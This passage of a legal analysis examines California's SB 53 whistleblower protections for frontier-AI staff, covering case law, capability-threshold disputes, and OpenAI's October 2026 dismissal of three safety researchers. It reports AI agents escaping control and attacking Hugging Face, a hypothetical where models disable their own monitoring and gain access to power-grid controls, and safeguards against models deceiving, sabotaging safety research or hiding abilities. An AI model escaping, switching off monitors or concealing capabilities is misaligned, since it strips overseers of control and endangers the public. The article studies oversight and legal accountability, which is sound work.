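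SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. This could matter to staff who build or test models for the military, although ordinary secrecy terms would not necessarily create a strict conflict.

Companies must notify covered employees of their rights in one of two ways. They can display a notice permanently in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or they can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it. The second method obliges the company to decide who is covered. This could help an employee later, because a company that had sent her the notice every year would find it awkward to argue in court that she was never covered.

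An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees. She can also ask for a temporary order, for example to prevent the company from dismissing her during the case. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether a refusal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. Once the employee has shown that her report contributed to the company's treatment of her, the company must meet a high standard of proof to justify that treatment.

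Luskin complains that the statute does not spell out other remedies common in whistleblower laws, such as back pay and compensation, and that it still allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI, however, expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other California laws intact. Luskin notes that the state's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and she thinks some AI staff may find such a claim easier to bring than one that must meet SB 53's definitions.

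The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI reports that the Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, a figure that SB 53 left unchanged. A large frontier developer with the minimum qualifying revenue, $500 million a year, takes in that much about every ten minutes. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, a hundred times as much, from a large developer that fails to comply with its safety framework. A retaliation lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more than either penalty.

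Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report that will give the public a little information about how staff are using the law. It must contain anonymized, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, without compromising a company's trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. The Attorney General does not have to count complaints that went only to a company's internal channel or a federal authority. A low number could therefore mean that staff have few concerns, prefer other routes, or are afraid to report.

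### How the bill narrowed during 2025

As amended on March 27, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covered all of a developer's employees and corporate officers. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. The quoted phrase originally extended coverage to outsiders, but it now restricts the law to certain employees.

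*SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of the bill, set out the case for protecting insiders. Most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate frontier AI models without inside information, so staff can identify problems that outsiders would miss. The committee had received no timely opposition and approved the bill 13 to 0.

In June, a group of experts advised legislators to consider protecting more than reports of lawbreaking. Newsom had convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding 2024 bill. The experts observed that a company could clearly create a risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, yet break no existing law. By mid-July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 protected all of a large developer's employees. It also barred the developer from using contracts or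 policies to silence outside firms that helped it assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff.

California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's September 2 version, still described protections for employees and contractors. Three days later, amendments replaced "employee" with "covered employee" and removed contractors from the protections. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists that removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

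Other parts of the bill also changed over the summer, and some of the changes narrowed its protections. The July version had counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it had included models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. It had also let an employee report that her company's activities posed a catastrophic risk without having to believe that they posed a specific and substantial danger. Other changes helped whistleblowers. The required number of victims fell from more than 100 to more than 50, and employees could now report any breach of the transparency act, whereas the March version had covered only false or misleading statements about risk.

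Who asked for the September amendments is unclear. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the reasons for the changes, he said he could not remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

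Billen's colleague Sunny Gandhi gave the newspaper a fuller explanation, saying that AI companies feared insiders would reveal trade secrets or drag them into damaging disputes. Gandhi thought that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly. Every draft of SB 53 protected outside reports only if they went to government authorities, so a good argument against protecting leaks to the press did not apply to it. The final law also keeps those reports out of public records. The risk to trade secrets was therefore modest from the start, though an investigation can be expensive for a company even when it has done nothing wrong.

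Critics thought the amendments excluded people who were likely to see problems. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and argued for the broadest possible definition of who is covered. The San Francisco Public Press adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. LawAI sees one advantage in covering the narrower group, because people responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports. That supports choosing a biologist responsible for safety over a product manager, but it doesn't justify excluding a contractor who does the biologist's job.

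The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a different objection. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly committee's September analysis, they argued that existing law worked because it protected reports of illegal acts, so everyone knew where the line was. In research, they wrote, people may disagree significantly about which actions create a risk, and terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are inherently subjective. This fairly describes many disputes over capability thresholds, but protecting fewer employees did not make those terms clearer for those still covered.

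## Whether a disagreement over a threshold is a protected disclosure

An employee who reports only that her company has misjudged a capability threshold probably has no protection under SB 53, because the law protects reports of dangers and violations, and a misjudged threshold is not necessarily either. Her report can be protected if she can explain how the mistake endangers people or which legal duty it breaks. No court appears to have decided a threshold dispute under SB 53 yet, so the best guidance comes from older cases involving a police chief, a college dean, a nuclear plant and a chain of funeral homes.

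### Why a crossed threshold is not yet a danger

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the danger to come from the developer's "activities", so a model's abilities are not enough by themselves. A company could train a model that can explain how to make nerve gas, test it on an isolated computer and then delete it without putting the public in much danger. The employee has to connect the ability to something the company is doing, such as releasing the model or letting badly supervised staff use it.

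Companies also set some thresholds below the point where they expect serious harm. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe even though the models might already have crossed the automated-research threshold. If an employee cited METR's review as evidence that the models had crossed that threshold, the company could cite the same review as expert opinion that the danger was low.

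Even when a model has a dangerous ability, safeguards may keep people from using it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. An employee who was certain that it had might have been right, but OpenAI was already using safeguards meant to stop attackers from exploiting the model, so she would have needed to show that these were likely to fail.

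A model can also be dangerous without crossing a threshold. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which an ordinary specialist could presumably give. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires a model to replace people with much rarer expertise. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, which might satisfy the statute but not the threshold. An employee worried about such a model may do better to report the danger without mentioning the threshold, so that she does not have to argue about what it means. She would still have to explain what the model provides beyond textbooks and websites.

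Some legal advice makes the danger ground sound broader than it is. CEB's guide for lawyers, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, lists "emergent capabilities" among the things employees may safely report. A surprising new ability is a good reason to investigate a model, but an employee who reports one can rely on the danger ground only if she links it to a possible catastrophe.

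Employees whose job is to test models face a further complication. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects an internal report of a violation even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, as Advocate's *This is not a race* explains. SB 53's own whistleblower section lacks that wording, so a company might argue that a tester who passes an alarming result to her manager is only doing her job. This argument should fail, because covered employees are by definition people responsible for dealing with these risks, and the danger ground would protect very little if it excluded what they report in the course of their work.

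### What makes a danger specific

SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" closely follows the "substantial and specific danger" in the federal law that protects government whistleblowers. The leading case on those words concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told the Washington Post that a lack of money had left her force short of officers, and the Department of the Interior later dismissed her.

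The board that hears federal employment disputes ruled against Chambers. According to the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the board thought she had merely disagreed with "considered judgments". It applied a rule that protects a policy disagreement only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. The court held that this rule applies to accusations of gross mismanagement, and that the board should not have used it for warnings about public safety.

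When the case returned two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. The court protected Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had identified a cause and a harm that had already happened, and her experience in public safety made her belief more reasonable. But the court did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because that figure alone did not show any danger.

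"This model has crossed the threshold" is more like the budget figure than the accidents. A listener might infer a danger from it, but only by adding facts about who can use the model and what protections are in place. A tester would be on firmer ground if she reported that the filters had let through 20 of 100 requests for help with a particular pathogen and that the company planned to release the model on Monday. (These figures are illustrative.)

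The likelihood of harm is harder to deal with. In the cases the Federal Circuit reviewed, successful whistleblowers had pointed to past harm or to detailed circumstances that made harm likely. An AI catastrophe may be unlikely in any given year but still well worth preventing. Suppose a tester thinks a release carries a 1 in 500 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths, but SB 53's requirement of more than 50 victims applies to the disaster itself, not to the expected toll. A court would still have to decide whether a 1 in 500 chance is "material". It probably should accept fairly low odds when the possible harm is so large, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as foreseeable, not probable.

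A federal court decided Chambers's case under a law for federal employees, so it does not bind California courts. But California judges may use such cases as a guide when the federal and California laws are similar in wording and purpose, and here the wording is nearly identical.

### What rule a wrong determination breaks

Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but the section does not require those assessments to be correct. If staff followed the framework and honestly reached a wrong conclusion, the company has probably complied.

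The framework's wording can change this. Suppose one company promises extra security "if we determine that a model can design a novel virus", and another promises it "if a model can design a novel virus". Both companies test a model, wrongly conclude that it can't, and don't add the extra security. The first company has kept its promise, but the second has arguably broken its own, however careful its staff were. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is closer to the first kind, because it depends on what the company determines.

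Vague thresholds also make a breach hard to prove. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to levels of risk, which could let an employee compare a result with a number. However, people can still disagree about how to calculate the number, as they did over whether Anthropic had doubled the pace of AI progress.

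A procedural lapse is much easier to report than a disagreement over a threshold. For example, a company may have skipped a required test or left an important result out of its published risk summary. An employee who thinks a determination is wrong should therefore look for a lapse that might have caused the mistake.

An employee does not have to prove that the company broke the law. The most useful decision on this point is the California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College Dist.* (2012). Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a dean, told her superiors that several college policies were illegal, including one that let students register while they owed fees. She later lost her post as dean. At trial, the two sides' legal experts disagreed about whether a college had to turn away students who owed money.

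The trial judge told the jury that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" were not protected disclosures, and Mize-Kurzman lost. The California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It accepted that the rule could apply to an employee who only thinks a policy is unwise or wasteful, but an employee who reasonably believes a policy is illegal is protected even if lawyers could debate the point. The court also held that an employee's motives do not matter, so a company could not defeat a claim by showing that the employee disliked her manager.

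This decision binds California's trial courts when they apply section 1102.5, although another court of appeal or the state's Supreme Court could disagree with it. SB 53 uses the same words, "reasonable cause to believe", so courts will probably read its protection for reporting violations the same way.

Whether an employee's disagreement is protected can therefore depend on how she expresses it. If she says that her company has set its biology threshold too high, she is criticising a policy, but if she says that it has failed to apply the threshold in its published framework, she is alleging a violation and may be protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

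### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early public test of these ideas. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

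OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the system card. Indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, led it to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

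Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The point about clarifying rules before release is persuasive, because a company that can explain what its framework means in the same document that announces a new model can adjust its rules to suit that model.

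The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and the complaint has had no known outcome.

The Midas Project is an outside group, so it did not risk losing a job at OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee had made the same complaint to the Attorney General, she would have had a good claim to protection even if OpenAI's reading of its framework was correct. She would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the framework, and OpenAI could hardly call her reading unreasonable after admitting that the wording was ambiguous. She also would not have had to be a covered employee.

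Now suppose that another employee accepted OpenAI's reading but thought the model did have long-range autonomy. Her disagreement would be purely technical. But under that reading, a model with both abilities needs the extra safeguards, so if she was right, the company had omitted safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI would answer that it had followed its process and reached an honest judgment. She could still argue that she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, especially since the company had no definitive test to prove her wrong. This argument is probably the best way to bring technical dissent under the violation ground, but it works only when a specific duty depends on the disputed ability.

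### Which document has legal force

SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, so if an employee reports a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's lawyers may regard that policy as voluntary.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by Calvin, who called the compliance framework weaker than the policy and said that it contained no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. It is reasonable for a company to want flexibility when the technology changes so quickly, but it also means fewer promises that an employee can accuse the company of breaking. If Calvin is right, a breach of the policy's rules on internal use would be especially hard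 to present as a breach of the law.

An employee could respond that the Responsible Scaling Policy has legal force too. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the policy seems to fit that description whatever Anthropic calls it. The company could answer that the law requires one framework and it has chosen which document to use. No court seems to have settled this, and a reasonable employee might well believe either position. She would be safer if she found the matching duty in the compliance framework and cited both documents.

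A second complaint against OpenAI shows how a separate legal document can help a critic. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not publish tiers for its next three major releases. It assessed the two main models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

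An employee could report the missing tiers by comparing OpenAI's promise with its system cards, without having to judge how dangerous any of these models was. But her report would be of little help to a colleague who thought that OpenAI had assessed a model and reached the wrong conclusion.

### False and misleading statements

Section 22757.12 also bans materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and what large developers say about complying with their frameworks. LawAI notes that, for the first time, employees have legal protection when they correct a company's claims about its safety framework, but only if they go to an authority.

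The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely calls a model safe after refusing to look at the test results may meet only the first condition.

Most ordinary mistakes about thresholds would fall under this exception. A fair-minded dissenter who writes that reasonable experts could agree with the company has also almost conceded that its statement was reasonable and therefore lawful. She could still rely on the danger ground, because a model can be dangerous even if the company had good reasons to think it safe.

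A company is more likely to lose the exception if it hides a fact than if it makes a debatable judgment. California alleges facts of this kind in its dispute with OpenAI over a July cyberattack. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state opened a formal investigation after the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29. The state sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

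The complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But an employee who had noticed the gap between the assurances and the monitoring before July would have had something definite to report, without needing to claim that anyone had misjudged a model's abilities.

When companies redact the documents that SB 53 requires, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, which could help an employee whose claim depends on what the company knew when it published a reassuring sentence.

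### When experts disagree

The employee lost in the case most like a threshold dispute, the Ninth Circuit's *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016). Sanders was a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant in Washington state, where managers rated safety reports from Alpha, the most serious, to Delta. In 2010 they rated a report about a former worker's unreturned access badge as a Charlie, and Sanders thought it should be a Bravo. He told the plant manager that he would "let it go as a Charlie" but did not agree. The company dismissed him the next year. It said he had improperly approved payments to a relative, but he claimed he was dismissed for his objection.

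Two of the three judges held that federal nuclear law did not protect what Sanders said. The company already knew about the badge and was dealing with it, and would have done so under either rating. Managers reached the ratings together and expected to disagree at times. The majority concluded that a "single expression of a difference of opinion" was too loosely connected to a concrete, ongoing safety concern.

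Judge Susan Graber dissented. She pointed out that the law did not require managers to have overlooked or hidden a problem, and she thought it should protect someone who insists on a faster or more complete solution. She also gave more weight to the end of Sanders's remark, where he repeated that he disagreed. The full court declined to rehear the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2016).

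The decision does not bind California's courts on SB 53, because it interprets a federal law for nuclear workers, but a company would cite it. A capability determination is also a rating that colleagues reach together, and they usually know about the dissenter's evidence.

The comparison with Sanders is strongest when the rating makes little practical difference. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as though it has crossed the lower weapons threshold, so a tester who insists that it has crossed is in much the same position as Sanders. The tester has a much better case if the company will leave out a safeguard because of the determination. It would also help to state the specific danger she fears, and to do so repeatedly. The judges contrasted Sanders with a carpenter who had won an earlier case after raising "particular, repeated concerns" about radioactive tools.

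Judges may also hold experts to a higher standard. In the Fifth Circuit's *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), three former employees of a funeral company claimed that it had dismissed them for complaining about its accounts. One of them, Laura Waldon, was a certified accountant who thought that internal financial statements broke a guideline on when to record revenue. But she knew that the guideline did not apply to internal statements, and she could have checked the company's public filings with the financial regulator for the same fault.

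The court accepted that the law protects a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong. But it asked what a reasonable person with Waldon's training and experience would have believed, and ruled against her. It did not decide whether someone without her knowledge would have won. The same court later ruled against another employee with accounting expertise, according to Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment on SOX Whistleblower Claim*.

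These decisions are also federal and do not bind a California court on SB 53, but it would be natural for a judge to treat a specialist this way. Expertise made Chambers's warning about traffic more credible, but it also made Waldon's failure to check the public filings harder to excuse. A biologist who tests models will get credit for recognising a danger that a lawyer would miss, but a court will also expect her to know the weaknesses of her own tests.

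If other qualified people share her view, that is good evidence that it is reasonable, but it may not be enough to win. In *Allen*, the judges thought reasonable people could disagree about whether Waldon's belief was reasonable, so they deferred to the official who had heard the evidence and found that it was not.

### First case: 1.97 against a threshold of 2

A hypothetical covered employee has seen METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's speed-up, thinks the true figure is above 2, and tells the Attorney General so. The variations below are also hypothetical, but the facts about METR and Anthropic are real.

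Her belief may be reasonable, since METR's estimates of the speed-up fell on both sides of 2, but on these facts SB 53 would probably not protect her. Faster research is not one of the incidents in the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, although it might eventually contribute to one. Anthropic also did not clearly break its policy by making a close judgment that the policy leaves to its leaders.

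Her position improves if she reports what the company told the public. She could argue that the "not yet" in the August report was a misleading statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its framework, because it left out the company's private doubts. Anthropic would reply that the statement was reasonable because its central estimate was below 2. The company might well win a case about the statement itself. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the statement broke the law, and the difference between the public and private versions gives her a respectable argument. Her argument would be stronger if the compliance framework contained a matching threshold.

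The claim becomes strong if the company privately estimates, say, 2.3 and an executive tells staff to write "below 2" anyway. That would be a false statement made in bad faith, and the employee could report it without doing her own calculations.

She could lose her protection if she relied on poor evidence. Suppose the company's estimate is 1.97 and hers is 2.05, but a colleague has already shown her that her figure includes a corrupted test run. Without that run, her estimate would be 1.8. (The 2.05 and 1.8 are illustrative.) If she reports 2.05 as proof that the company lied, a court could treat her much as the Fifth Circuit treated Waldon, because she knew something that undermined her complaint.

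The danger ground is relevant only if she reports a different kind of fact. In another illustrative case, the models doing the research have switched off their own monitoring 12 times in a month and have gained access to the controls of an outside power company. If she reasonably fears that the models could escape control and kill more than 50 people, she has a strong claim even if the disputed speed-up is only 1.5.

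### Second case: expert-level help with a weapon

The biologist on the testing team starts from a better position, because help with a biological weapon is one of the incidents SB 53 covers. In the crop disease exercise, she watched generalists who used a model match specialists, and she now believes the model gives expert-level help. Her company has decided that the model has not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. The exercise is real, but the variations below and their figures are illustrative.

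If she reports only that the company misread the exercise, her claim is uncertain. The participants were planning a defence, so she would have to explain why the result shows the model could also help an attacker. A crop disease might not hurt anyone directly, but an attack that destroyed more than $1 billion of crops could still count as a catastrophe if it also endangered public health or safety. Most importantly, she has not shown how an attacker would get the model's help if the company's filters work.

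Suppose she then tests the filters with 200 dangerous requests and 60 get through. The company plans to release the model to the public in a week. She can now describe what the model does, how an attacker could reach it and when the danger will begin, the kind of details the Federal Circuit looked for in Chambers's warning. The danger ground should protect her if she reports this, whether or not the model has crossed the company's threshold.

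A private model could also be dangerous. If the company had let 400 contractors use a version without filters, she could report that one of them might misuse it or give it to someone else. If only five vetted testers could use that version on an isolated computer, the danger would be much less specific, however capable the model was.

Her claim would also weaken if better evidence contradicted her. Suppose the company runs a laboratory trial in which 40 novices attempt a harmless version of the dangerous work, half of them with the model's help, and both halves fail at about the same rate. If the biologist has read these results and can't explain why the trial was misleading, a court might find that she no longer had reasonable cause for her belief. If she can point to a serious flaw, such as giving participants only an hour to learn to use the model, her belief could still be reasonable.

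An employee's report can be protected even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the company's records show that the model designed DNA that evaded screening for eight of ten pathogens, and she reports the danger on that basis. The next day, someone finds a programming error and corrects the figure to one of ten. She may still be protected because she had good reason to trust the records when she made the report. If she had ignored a correction she received the day before her report, she would probably lose her protection.

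In principle, she can gain protection without going outside the company. If she puts the evidence about the filters in her comments on a risk report, those comments go to the chief executive, who has authority over her. They could then be a protected disclosure as well as part of an ordinary scientific debate. She should state the danger plainly, because a court may not recognise a warning in a note that says only that the tests seem "inconclusive".

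### Whether the law should protect honest mistakes

The best argument for protecting honest mistakes is that nobody can know in advance which dissenters are right. If the law protected only those who later proved correct, a careful employee who was 70% sure that a model was dangerous would face a 30% chance of having no protection. Many people would stay silent, including most of those whose warnings would have been accurate. California already protects a reasonable mistake about what a framework means, so it would be odd for the law not to protect a reasonable mistake about a scientific question such as virology.

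The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they can do. A company that reads a mistaken warning about a biological weapon may waste a few weeks on extra tests, but many people could die if it never receives a correct one. The company should therefore not punish people for giving warnings, though it need not obey every one.

There are also good arguments against treating these disagreements as protected disclosures. Scientists often disagree, and a company must be able to make a decision without making everyone who disagreed a potential plaintiff. If almost any disagreement could lead to a lawsuit, managers might stop writing down their doubts or invite fewer people to review the evidence, which would make determinations worse. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might also file a weak safety complaint to protect herself, and under *Mize-Kurzman* her motive would not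 count against her if her belief was reasonable.

A company must also be able to judge the quality of its evaluators' work. If an evaluator repeatedly finds dangers that better tests rule out, the company has a legitimate reason to move her to another job. Protecting her reports does not require the company to keep trusting her results, although it may be hard to tell whether she was moved because her work was bad or because her conclusions were unwelcome.

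The requirement of reasonable cause handles most of these objections fairly well. It protects a specialist who has examined the evidence and drawn a defensible conclusion, but not one who ignores results she knows about. The larger weakness in SB 53 is the narrow range of subjects it covers. An employee can make a careful and correct argument that her company has crossed an early-warning threshold and still have no protection, because an early warning is meant to come before there is a specific danger to report.

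California could fix this without protecting every technical dispute if it protected covered employees who reasonably believe that a determination is wrong and say so to the people who made it, to the board or to the Attorney General. The company could still reject the argument and discipline someone who leaked secrets or invented data. Some weak complaints would be protected, but a developer that asks its staff to look for dangerous capabilities should accept reports from those who think they have found one.

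## Retaliation and how it is proved

Even when the law protects an employee's report, her company might dismiss her and give another reason. She then has to show that the report contributed to her dismissal.

Retaliation means punishing someone for making a protected report. Dismissal is the clearest form, but a demotion, pay cut or worse assignment can also count if it materially affects the employee's job. An employee who tests frontier models might have a claim if she lost access to unreleased ones, because she could no longer do her work. A manager who merely stops greeting her has probably not retaliated.

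Most employees in California work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for a bad reason or for none, as long as the reason isn't illegal. A court hearing a retaliation claim therefore decides whether the dismissal was illegal, not whether it was fair. An employee who did excellent work and broke no rules can still lose if she never made a protected report.

### The two stages of proof

Suppose the biologist tells the Attorney General that her company's filters let through 60 of 200 dangerous requests. Three weeks later the company fires her, saying she keeps missing deadlines. Section 1107.1(g) of the Labor Code divides her case into two stages.

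The employee must first prove that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. She would usually show that the people involved in the decision knew about the report, then point to the timing, a hostile email, or colleagues who missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs. If none of the people involved had heard of the report, her claim would fail at this stage.

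If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons independent of the report. This means the company must show that its claim is highly probable, though the law sets no percentage. If a jury thought there was a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the deadlines alone, the company should lose, although 65% would have been enough under the ordinary standard.

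The company must also show that it would have dismissed her anyway, not just that it could have. If it normally warns employees who miss deadlines, it will struggle to prove that it would have dismissed her without a warning.

Section 1102.6 sets the same test for reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. The California Supreme Court explained the test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who looked after a paint company's products in hardware stores, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that the company could avoid buying it back. He complained to the company's ethics hotline. The company later fired him, citing poor performance.

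A federal trial court ruled against Lawson under an older test, which requires the employer only to offer a legitimate reason and then requires the employee to prove that reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that the older test does not apply to these claims. An employee can concede that the company was honestly unhappy with her work and still win, if her report also contributed to the company's decision and the company can't prove it would have made the same decision without the report. SB 53 repeats the wording of section 1102.6 almost exactly, so courts will very probably read it the same way.

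Employers can still meet the higher standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court accepted that the county would have let an employee go for insubordination, disrespect and dishonesty even if she had not complained.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on problems that outside evaluators also study. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they published a week later, describes their jobs. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

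Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, so a person or another AI can read it for signs of a bad plan. A different design might make a model better at its tasks but hide some of that reasoning. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

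In September, a news article reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a design of this kind. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI reportedly found that the chats with him were set to delete messages automatically.

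OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations. OpenAI did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Chan reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

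Each researcher describes being given a different reason. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that it told him this orally but not in writing. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two colleagues (2026). Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

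Korbak and colleagues dispute all of it. They deny being the source of the September article, which they say harmed their own efforts to limit designs that nobody can monitor. Korbak says he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and coordinated his work with executives and board members. Wang says she had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and reported her mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message.

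They addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to bring in the outside auditors it had promised, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the case on October 29, with 11 sets of questions to be answered by November 13. According to Constantin, they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter puts public pressure on OpenAI, but individual members of Congress cannot force it to reply, whereas a court could order it to hand over the investigation file.

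### Whether the researchers made a protected report

If the dispute reached a court, the researchers could probably show that they were covered employees. Investigating an attack by escaped agents, checking whether anyone can monitor a model, and Wang's work on safety cases all appear to address the risk of critical safety incidents.

They would find it harder to show that they had made a protected report. METR and Redwood Research are not on SB 53's list of permitted recipients, so a conversation with either is not a protected disclosure, even if the company invited the evaluator in and told the employee to cooperate. Korbak's remark that talking to METR was his job is a good answer to the charge that he broke a rule, but permission to speak does not legally protect what an employee says. An at-will employer can usually dismiss someone for doing an authorised task in a way it dislikes.

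The most direct evidence of OpenAI's motives is what Korbak and Balesni say the company told them, and both statements concern their contact with outside organisations. This creates a problem of proof, because a jury that fully believed them would conclude that OpenAI dismissed them for something the law doesn't protect.

They would do better to rely on what they said inside the company. The Free Press Journal reports that the three had campaigned internally to keep AI systems' reasoning visible. Balesni was also in touch with executives and board members, who are likely to count as people with authority over him. A warning to any of those people could be protected, and if it contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. The October letter can't be that warning, because the researchers wrote it after losing their jobs.

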